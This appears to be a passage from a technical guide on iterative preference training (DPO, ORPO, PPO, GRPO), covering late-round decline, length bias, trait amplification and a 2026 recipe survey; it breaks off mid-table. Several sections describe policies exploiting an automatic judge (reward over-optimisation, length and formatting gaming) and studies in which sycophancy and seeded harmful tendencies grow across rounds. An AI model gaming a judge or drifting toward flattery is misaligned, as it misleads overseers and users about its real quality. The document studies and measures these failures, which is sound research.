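These arguments favor ORPO for the first round, where an SFT term is most useful, and DPO for the rest. The model from the first round can then generate its own preference pairs and serve as the first DPO reference. A developer who prefers ORPO throughout could restart each round from the pretrained model, or mix in examples from the original dataset, so that the policy doesn't imitate only its own answers.

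## How repeated rounds go wrong and how to notice

Most loops gain less with each round, and some then lose part of what they gained. The training loss does not show this, because each round uses new pairs and, if the reference resets, the loss starts again at 0.693. A developer has to test the model after each round, and the right test depends on how the loop is failing.

### Late-round decline

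*TPMM-DPO* measured a decline between rounds of iterative DPO and tested a remedy. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the plain version of iterative DPO reset the reference model each time. After each round, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, ranked the policy's answers to make the next set of pairs. The team then swapped the labels in a random 10% of those pairs. Plain iterative DPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% after the second round to 23.4% after the third.

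The team also varied the share of swapped labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, in percent and not adjusted for length. The runs in the last column used a reference model merged from earlier checkpoints.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
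| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without swapped labels, plain iterative DPO was still improving in the third round. With 10% of the labels swapped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance on 1,000 test prompts. But on prompts from UltraFeedback, which was not used in training, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. UltraRM's average score for the answers also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. A policy that had learned to exploit UltraRM would have raised that score, so the swapped labels are the more likely cause.

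In theory, random errors weaken the signal without reversing it, but wrongly labelled pairs keep a high weight in the gradient. If 10% of pairs are swapped, they supply about 45% of the total weight once the policy favors the truly better answers by a margin of 2. The next round starts from whatever the policy learned from those swapped pairs.

The merged reference is a weighted average of the parameters of all checkpoints so far:

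θ* = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

The weights α are positive and add up to one. The team learned them with a preference loss on the merged model, plus a bonus for spreading the weight over several checkpoints. Using the merged model as the reference raised the third-round length-adjusted win rate to 38.8%, compared with 31.6% for a plain average of the checkpoints. Without the bonus, nearly all the weight went to one checkpoint and much of the gain disappeared.

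Merging helped even when no labels were swapped, so it did more than protect against noise. The reason is unclear, because a reference that includes older checkpoints should hold the policy back. The evidence comes from one small model, three rounds and a single judge, GPT-4.1-nano, which also wrote the competing answers in the length-adjusted test.

Other loops turned at different points:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, ran plain iterative DPO for five rounds on Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, was highest after the first round. This loop had no judge. The chosen answer was simply the one that the model wrote after seeing the user's complaint, so the result may not carry over to loops with a good judge.
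- In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned to restructure formal proofs from its own attempts. One measure of proof quality peaked in the second round and two others in the third. The team attributes this to saturation, with the common improvements already learned.
- Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, saw accuracy on mathematics, code and general knowledge level off or dip after four or five rounds.
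- *BideDPO* (2025) reports a slight drop in the fourth round for an image-generation model. The researchers suspect overfitting to their automatic scoring.
- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to put another model's internal activations into words. Over as many as six rounds the gains shrank, while the text within each output became more repetitive.

A developer therefore can't fix the number of rounds in advance. The reported score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. The best checkpoint may differ from one quality to another, as it did for *ImProver 2*.

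### Exploiting the judge

In another kind of failure, the judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls. To measure this without the expense of human labelling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised against the second model while tracking the gold model's score.

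DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises much as reinforcement learning against a reward model does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained on preference pairs with DPO, IPO and a third loss, using seven values of β for each. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, and the smallest model declined almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO.

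A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also described these curves well:

R = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL

R is the gain in quality, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). By this formula, a policy that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence has 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's divergence keeps only 61%. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less of the gain than overshooting.

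Neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted win rate among models of the same size. One reason, as with likelihood displacement, is that two policies with the same loss can give very different probabilities to answers that nobody has judged.

These were single offline runs. In a loop, such answers would appear among the new samples, and the judge could mark them down. That correction depends on the judge scoring them accurately. The online runs of Tang and colleagues also over-optimised eventually.

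The most familiar weakness of judges is a bias toward longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can amplify even a small length bias in the data. In the Anthropic dialogues, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but a Pythia model trained on them with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller β values led to longer answers.

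Their remedy charges the reward α for every token. Carrying that charge through the DPO derivation gives

L = − log σ(margin + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the extra term is 0.5, and the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Training thus learns less from wins that length could explain. On the dialogues, models trained this way with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of an ordinary DPO model with β = 0.5, and their win rate was nearly 20% higher.

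*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long answers, and reports better performance with answers 10 to 40% shorter. Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues used the length penalty on their 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than without it. A policy can also raise a judge's score in other ways, such as a confident tone or heavy formatting, and adjusting the score for length does not correct for those.

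Over several rounds, the best safeguard is a second judge that never labels training pairs. If the first judge's score rises and the second's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the first judge. It also helps to track the KL divergence from the original model, because divergence from a reference that resets each round would look small every time, even if the total drift is large.

### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

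Repeated rounds can also leave too little difference between chosen and rejected answers for the model to learn from. As a policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in a loop where Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from each round, and over four rounds the gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank to a ninth of its original size.

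They explain the consequences through the DPO gradient, which contains the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Under some smoothness assumptions, this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers, so the DPO gradient approaches zero as the answers converge.

Small gradients can still do harm, because Adam scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so can still make sizeable updates. The labels also become less reliable as the gap shrinks. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 gives the right label 73% of the time, and a gap of one ninth only 53%. At 53%, the labels are almost as unreliable as in the row of the *TPMM-DPO* table where half the labels were wrong and the model learned nothing.

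In every round of the proposed remedy, the current policy and the initial SFT model each write seven answers to each prompt, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer. The full method also trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and replaces the chosen answer with that model's best answer if the new one scores higher. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 8.7%.

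| Source of the pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Rejected answers also from the initial model | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Full method | 20.5 | 27.9 | – | – |

(Two rounds of the full method take as many DPO runs as four rounds of the others. Another table in the paper gives 24.1 for its first round.)

The ordinary loop kept improving while its gap shrank, so a narrow gap is an early warning. The older rejected answers clearly helped, and the full method beat the ordinary loop on AlpacaEval 2 for all five models tested, though only slightly for the smallest. The full method's answers were also longer, at 2,063 characters against 1,882. Replacing self-judging with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge improved both methods, but a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference.

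*DRIFT* takes its rejected answers from real conversations in which the user was dissatisfied. Its dataset has 10,467 such conversations and 4,378 in which the user was satisfied. In each round, the policy writes a new answer to the same prompt, and that answer becomes the chosen one without any judging. In the five-round test, the WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 52.5 by the fourth round, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

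The gains were less clear on UltraFeedback. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 37.7% to 40.5%, but its length-adjusted win rate had fallen from 39.7% to 37.1%.

### Traits that grow from round to round

Fixed rejected answers keep the gap open, but they also push the policy away from the same answers in every round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* shows where this can lead. The study seeded each model with one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, misanthropy, hopelessness, sycophancy, harmful tendencies (which the paper calls misalignment), or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. It then trained the models on their own outputs for many rounds. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 1 to 100 on twelve everyday questions, and a trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's level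 in the fourth round or later.

The DPO experiments covered four of the traits in Qwen3-4B. The researchers seeded each trait with 100 pairs and then used 40 to 160 new pairs per round. The chosen answers came from the previous round's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When training continued from the previous round's weights, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back.

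Restarting from the initial weights each round prevented nearly all of this. The only exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

A simplified calculation suggests why restarting helps. Let t be how much more strongly the latest model favors answers with the trait than the initial model does, in log-odds. Training on pairs that contrast the latest model's answers with the initial model's pushes in the direction of that difference, so each round adds k · t, where k depends on β and the number of updates. If the round continues from the latest weights, the result is (1 + k) · t, which is more than t. If it restarts from the initial weights, the result is k · t, which is less than t unless k is above 1. With k = 0.5 and a starting value of 1, three rounds give 3.4 when continuing and 0.125 when restarting.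 A large dataset and a constant learning rate raise k, which fits the exception.

Under SFT, where each round normally restarted, traits mostly persisted or faded, and when they did grow, small changes could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples but almost vanished with 26. When the researchers reran the cases where traits had grown under SFT with new random seeds, the growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the seeded model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. When the models trained on free-standing documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

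The DPO experiments use an artificial preference rule that always favors the newer model's answer, regardless of content, to imitate users who keep preferring the latest version. In an ordinary loop, both answers come from the same policy, and a trait becomes more common only if the judge favors it or something correlated with it. The experiments show how the effects of a consistent preference accumulate across rounds, but not how often real judges have such a preference.

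Some real methods come close to the rule. *DRIFT* always prefers the policy's own new answer to a fixed old one. It reports no rise in toxic output or in successful attempts to bypass the model's safety training, but personality traits need a separate test. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the rejected answers often come from the initial model too, although a judge still selects both the preferred and the rejected answers.

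Coherence scores may not reveal the problem. Under SFT, amplified models often broke down into strings of emojis or repeated phrases. Under DPO, GPT-4o-mini still rated most answers as coherent even though the sentences had shrunk to short fragments by the fourth round. The models' uncertainty about the next token at first increased as the trait grew, so a check for falling variety would also have missed the problem. In three runs with small β, this uncertainty later dropped sharply, along with coherence.

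The trait test takes only a few dozen neutral questions. Evaluators put the same questions to every checkpoint and score the answers for traits that users tend to reward, such as flattery, excessive optimism and hedging. Reading the training data is no substitute, because Olmo 3 picked up sycophancy from pairs that looked neutral. The study used small datasets and only two model families, so the safest interpretation is that continuing from the last weights carries a risk that restarting mostly avoids. Restarting may also discard some wanted improvements.

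### Higher scores, narrower abilities

Repeated training can improve a model's target score while making the model less capable in other ways, which Wu and colleagues call self-improvement reversal. They trained three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with repeated SFT, repeated DPO or an alternation of the two, and examined the Mistral-7B runs more closely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternation, measured at the best checkpoint of each.

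They first tested whether the improved models could solve problems that the first model couldn't. They collected the problems that a later model solved and the first one didn't when each model gave only its most likely answer, then let the first model try each problem up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. The researchers conclude that training mainly taught the models to select right answers they could already produce.

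That conclusion needs some care because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A near-perfect result therefore only rules out problems that the first model almost never solved. Going from 5% to reliable success is a real gain for a user who reads one answer, but for a developer who plans further rounds, it suggests that the loop is using up the abilities it started with.

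Both right and wrong answers became less varied under all three methods. The researchers sampled 50 answers per problem and measured the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity in meaning and the share of distinct equations. Repeated DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than repeated SFT.

To test other abilities, they trained on GSM8K and then tested on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Repeated SFT and the alternating method lowered overall accuracy, while repeated DPO raised it. All three widened the gap between easy and hard problems, which the paper measures as

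(accuracy at level 1 − accuracy at level 5) / accuracy at level 1

The ratio can rise even when the model improves on both easy and hard problems. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the ratio goes from 0.80 to 0.82. The wider gap under DPO therefore doesn't establish, on its own, the paper's interpretation that progress on easy problems came at the expense of hard ones. Tracking accuracy at each level is clearer.

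Later results are mixed, so narrowing is a common risk but not an inevitable one. *DRIFT* sampled 128 answers per prompt and mapped them by meaning. Over 50 prompts, plain iterative DPO covered less of the high-reward region than the loop whose rejected answers had drawn real complaints. But the trained checkpoints of *ImProver 2* beat the untrained model at almost every number of attempts, so training did more than make the first attempt more reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised scores by two points or less in mathematics, science, factual accuracy and code, none of which the loop had targeted.

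Repeated rounds can make a model more reliable on some problems while it loses the ability to solve others. This has happened if the current model scores higher than the initial model with one attempt per problem but lower with 64. Mixing answers from an earlier policy into the training data, as the Gemma loop did, is the remedy with the most direct support.

### What to measure each round

All these tests need a fixed set of prompts outside the training data. Telling a two-point fall in win rate from chance takes about 5,000 prompts per checkpoint if the two results are independent. Comparing the checkpoints directly on the same prompts usually takes fewer.

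The responses in the table are starting points. Most have support from only one or two experiments, and some, such as replacing a judge that the policy has learned to exploit, are based on reasoning about how the failure works rather than on tests in repeated training.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on held-out prompts, by a judge that labels no training pairs | A fall from the previous round that is larger than chance | Return to the best checkpoint, check the labels for errors, and try a merged reference |
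| The training judge's score beside the second judge's | The first rises and the second does not | Stop, improve or replace the training judge, and raise β |
| KL divergence from the original model | Quality flat or falling while the divergence grows | Use fewer updates or a larger β |
| Answer length, with raw and length-adjusted win rates | Longer answers without a better adjusted rate | Add a length charge to the loss or filter pairs by length. If answers shrink instead, as in some online mathematics runs, check the reference setting |
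| Score gap within pairs, and agreement between two judges | A shrinking gap, or agreement close to 50% | Use harder prompts or more samples, take rejected answers from an older model, or stop |
| Implicit reward of chosen answers, with samples from sensitive prompts | A steep fall, or worse behavior in the samples | Treat it as likelihood displacement and filter out near-identical pairs |
| Traits on neutral questions, and sentence length | Steady drift over several rounds | Restart from the initial weights with the newest pairs, and look for the trait in the judge's choices |
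| Success with one attempt and with many, next-token entropy, and repetition within answers | Better with one attempt but worse with many, or falling variety | Mix in answers from earlier policies, or stop |
| Untrained tasks, by level of difficulty | Lower accuracy on any level that matters | Add training data for those tasks, or return to an earlier checkpoint |

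## Choosing between SFT, DPO, ORPO and RL

The right method depends on the task, the data and the source of reward. Comparisons between methods often fail to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the algorithm. The best-known example is the 2024 dispute over DPO and PPO.

### The DPO and PPO dispute of 2024

In early 2024, the leading chat products relied on PPO, while many of the best academic results came from DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on dialogue, safety and code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and concluded that well-tuned PPO was better.

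Their safety experiment is the most informative, because they improved DPO's data step by step. They started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on a general instruction dataset and trained it on SafeRLHF, whose pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. In the table, helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a published safety-trained model.

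| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6 | +4.47 |

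Plain DPO trailed PPO by 44 points on safety, and better data closed the gap. It is less clear how much of the helpfulness gap comes from the data. Removing pairs of two safe answers lowered helpfulness from +2.46 to −2.86 because only those pairs rewarded it. But iterative DPO, which used fresh answers and a learned reward model, also stayed far below PPO on helpfulness.

On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Generating new answers, as iterative DPO does, closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% of cases and iterative DPO to PPO in 28%, with ties in the rest.

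DPO looked worst on code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments, which suggests a failed run more than a limit of the method. On APPS, another programming benchmark, iterative DPO used only five sampled programs per problem. If all five were wrong, a solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. The chosen and rejected answers in those pairs came from different sources, so the model could lower its loss by learning to tell the sources apart. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, both answers came from the policy, and online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics.

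PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts after SFT, but only 18.0% after PPO with a batch size of 64. Normalizing the advantages raised the PPO result to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly followed the policy raised it to 44.4%. These changes added 26 points in total, more than the final PPO run's 10-point lead over iterative DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did no better than SFT. The same changes made little difference on dialogue.

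Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on the same labelled data. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets, once directly with DPO and once by fitting a reward model to the same pairs and running PPO on the same prompts. The table gives average scores across six benchmark categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
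| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more. Models trained with DPO on 14 different datasets had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO's lead over DPO was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. PPO was therefore less sensitive to this bad data, but it was not safer in general.

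Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average by another 0.6 points. Most of the gain was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. PPO can also use unlabelled prompts. With the large reward model and prompts from the mathematics training set, accuracy reached 62%. A broader mix of extra prompts did not help, and with Llama 3 8B it cut the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9.

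Even the 0.7-point difference between PPO and DPO is not due to the algorithm alone, because PPO trained on answers generated during training and DPO trained on a fixed set. Separating the effects of the algorithm and the data requires giving DPO newly generated answers too. Lanchantin and colleagues did this and found that GRPO had no consistent advantage over DPO.

### Why DPO and RLHF should agree

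DPO is derived to have the same optimal policy as RLHF, but Xu and colleagues argue that it can fail in more ways. They prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, and give a counterexample to the converse. In it, a reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO could never reach it because the KL penalty for the third answer would be infinite.

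The example works only because the reference probability is exactly zero, and a language model does not assign zero probability to any answer in normal sampling. If the third answer has any probability, some reward function fits the pair equally well and leads RLHF to the same policy. The data contain no judgment of the third answer, so they don't determine how likely it should be, and in practice the two methods treat such answers differently. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept it low.

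*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Fitting a reward model and then running RL leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and that training finds the optimum. If the objective includes a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the optimum. The result holds regardless of how much data there is or what range of answers it covers.

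The two methods can produce different policies when the reward model is more flexible than the policy. Suppose a policy chooses between a long and a short answer and must use the same odds for two equally common kinds of prompt. The long answer's reward is 3 points higher than the short answer's on the first kind and 1 point lower on the second. The reference model writes each answer half the time, and β is 1.

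- RLHF averages the rewards. The long answer leads by 1 point on average, so the policy writes it σ(1) = 73% of the time.
- DPO fits the judges' choices. They prefer the long answer in σ(3) = 95% of the first kind of pair and σ(−1) = 27% of the second. The average is 61%, and the policy writes the long answer that often.

RLHF gives more weight to the strong preference because a reward can keep growing, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 100%. The two methods would agree if the policy could use separate odds for each kind of prompt, or if the reward model had the same restriction as the policy.

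This probably explains little of the measured gap. Reward models usually start from the same network as the policy, and when Ivison and colleagues used a reward model five times as large, the average rose by only 0.6 points.

### Why a judge may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so only the data differed. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the original pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Online DPO outperformed offline DPO with the same number of updates. It also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the original pairs.

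This is puzzling, because all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the same pairs, and sampling more summaries cannot add to it.

Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Training finds a fairly simple reward model that fits the preference pairs, and RL then looks for a policy that scores well under that model. DPO has to find the policy directly, among many more possibilities, most of which are not the best policy for any simple reward model.

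Several of their results support this. A reward model with a single output score ranked held-out pairs more accurately than one built from a policy's token probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size. Two rival explanations fit the results less well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the gain did not come simply from more samples. The gain remained when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so it did not depend on a wide range of writers.

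The evidence from other tasks is less clear. Ivison and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers across their benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score by 5.8 points, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it by 10.3. Judging answers on these benchmarks was evidently harder to learn than judging summaries.

The argument is also not needed when an automatic check supplies the labels. The check provides information that the original pairs lack, so each new answer gets a reliable label. This is enough to explain why online DPO beat offline DPO on mathematics. How easily a judge can be learned matters most for chat and summaries, where the reward model must be trained on a limited set of comparisons.

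### What the comparisons support for each task

For open-ended chat, DPO on good preference pairs achieves most of the gain that PPO does. In Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, DPO raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8, and PPO raised it to 54.4. DPO also raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than about a point. For developers who want further gains, a good next step is to train on newly generated answers labeled by a reliable judge. PPO or GRPO is worth the extra work mainly for teams that already run RL.

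For safety, the choice of preference pairs matters more than the choice of algorithm. Training needs some pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, and others in which both answers are safe and the more helpful one is preferred. Razin and colleagues showed that pairs of near-identical refusals can make a model less safe.

For mathematics and code that can be checked automatically, the choice is between GRPO and online or semi-online DPO. Offline DPO is a useful first step but misses much of the gain these methods achieve. If every training problem comes with a complete, good solution, SFT is worth trying first, since it beat both DPO and GRPO on Hossain and Karmaker's extraction task.

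Fewer direct comparisons cover agent tasks, in which a model takes several steps and uses tools. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate a problem into logical formulas, send them to the Z3 solver, read its response and correct mistakes. A teacher model, which needed to succeed only some of the time, wrote the training attempts. SFT used the attempts that reached the right answer with a meaningful formal argument. DPO then contrasted these with attempts that failed or that reached the right answer on weak formal grounds.

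The table covers 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy per attempt: untrained, SFT, DPO | All four attempts right: untrained, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6, 96.0, 97.0 | 64.1, 89.2, 91.7 |
| 9B | 94.8, 97.2, 97.7 | 85.8, 92.3, 93.4 |
| 27B | 99.1, 98.9, 99.5 | 97.7, 97.1, 98.6 |

SFT accounted for most of the gain at 4 and 9 billion parameters. DPO added a little at every size and reduced the number of tokens per attempt. Part of DPO's effect may come from longer training. On five harder benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model got all four attempts right on 40.9% of problems after SFT, 43.9% after DPO, and 44.0% after more SFT with the same computation as DPO. DPO kept a small lead in accuracy per attempt, at 60.3% against 59.1%.

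These attempts took only three or four model turns on average. In longer tasks, one score for the whole attempt gives little information about which step went wrong. A model may also hardly ever succeed, and neither DPO nor RL can reward successes that never occur. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that trained stably on real software bugs but didn't learn to fix them. The remedy was to have it learn from a stronger model.

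### Confident errors after each stage

Some applications pass a question to a person when the model assigns its own answer a low probability. This works only if wrong answers usually have lower probabilities than right ones. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how post-training affects this difference, using 22,267 short factual questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the same P that ORPO uses, was at least 0.95.

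The table follows Llama-3.1-8B through the three stages of Tülu 3. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Confident right answers (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| SFT | 258 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 852 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

SFT quadrupled confident errors, and DPO added the largest number of them. Confident right answers also increased, so a high probability still usually meant a right answer, but less reliably than before. A developer who relies on a probability threshold should set it again after the last training stage.

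Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format rather than the trained weights. When Huang and colleagues gave finished chat models the same plain prompts as pretrained models, the increase shrank by about half for Mistral-7B and by 85% for Llama-3-8B. This contradicts the paper's claim that the weights account for most of the increase. The format is less likely to explain the rise from SFT to DPO and RL, because all three checkpoints are chat models tested under the same protocol.

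The exact counts may also be unreliable, because two of the paper's tables conflict. One shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52% to 42% with instruction training, while the other implies that it rose from 36% to 48%.

Training for too long made the problem worse. Over repeated DPO passes, Mistral-7B's confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. The proposed remedy limits the margin in the DPO loss:

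L = − log σ(min(margin, M))

Once a pair's margin exceeds M, the pair no longer affects training. M is at most 3.8 and is smaller when the reference model is less certain. With this limit, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. But ordinary DPO had the same accuracy and nearly as few confident errors after one pass, so stopping early works almost as well.

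### Training recipes in 2026

Open recipes like Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 still run SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Verma uses the same order to train a web agent. The DPO stage trains on the results of safety checks, and in the RL stage the model acts in a live browser.

Other recipes skip DPO and go straight from SFT to RL. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon used to train a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Amazon ran SFT on 9 million examples, then seven RL stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents, search and, last, human preferences.

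The order of the stages depends mainly on how easily a policy could exploit each reward. Reasoning and coding come early because their automatic checks are hard to exploit. The preference stage comes last because its judge scores open-ended answers, so the policy spends the least time training against the least reliable reward. In most stages, the team removed prompts that the model always or never solved, because GRPO can learn nothing from them.

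Most stages improved the skills they targeted. Coding RL raised the LiveCodeBench score from 68.6 to 75.9, and the preference stage raised the win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Reasoning RL improved performance on science questions but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 90.8 to 88.0, so the model's strength in competition mathematics came from SFT. The order of the stages did not protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same weights.

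At the frontier, the newest pattern is to train several specialists and combine them in one model. Lambert and Timbers trace it to MiMo Flash v2, which had about six specialist teachers in January 2026. DeepSeek V4, like Nemotron 3 Ultra, uses more than ten. Each teacher goes through SFT and then RL in its own field. The student then writes its own answers, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant teacher. At each position, the loss is

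KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ_v π(v) · log(π(v) / π_T(v))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and π_T is the teacher. This is the penalty from the RLHF objective with a teacher in place of the reference model. Unlike a single score at the end, it provides feedback on every token of the student's own answer. Lambert and Timbers give a further reason for the change, which is that mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one RL run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Separate teams can also work on separate teachers.

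Some recipes don't follow this pattern. Kimi K2.5 uses SFT followed by joint RL on text and images, and GLM-5 uses RL in stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. None of the six 2026 recipes in the survey lists a DPO stage.

Small models can also be trained with a combination of these methods. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model that scores 94% on AIME 2026. The team first trained it on millions of filtered solutions, then alternated SFT on its current weaknesses with RL on checkable problems.

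None of the 15 recipes that Lambert and Timbers survey, from InstructGPT to GLM-5, uses ORPO, and neither does Rufus-Air. The survey is selective, so a smaller release may have used it, but ORPO has evidently not become a standard stage in major releases. This fits the finding that ORPO needs separate SFT to match DPO.

### A decision table

The table suggests where to start. The hardware column assumes a model of about 8 billion parameters.

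| Data at hand | Source of reward | Hardware | Repeated rounds | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good example answers, no comparisons | None | One large GPU with LoRA, several for full training | No | SFT |
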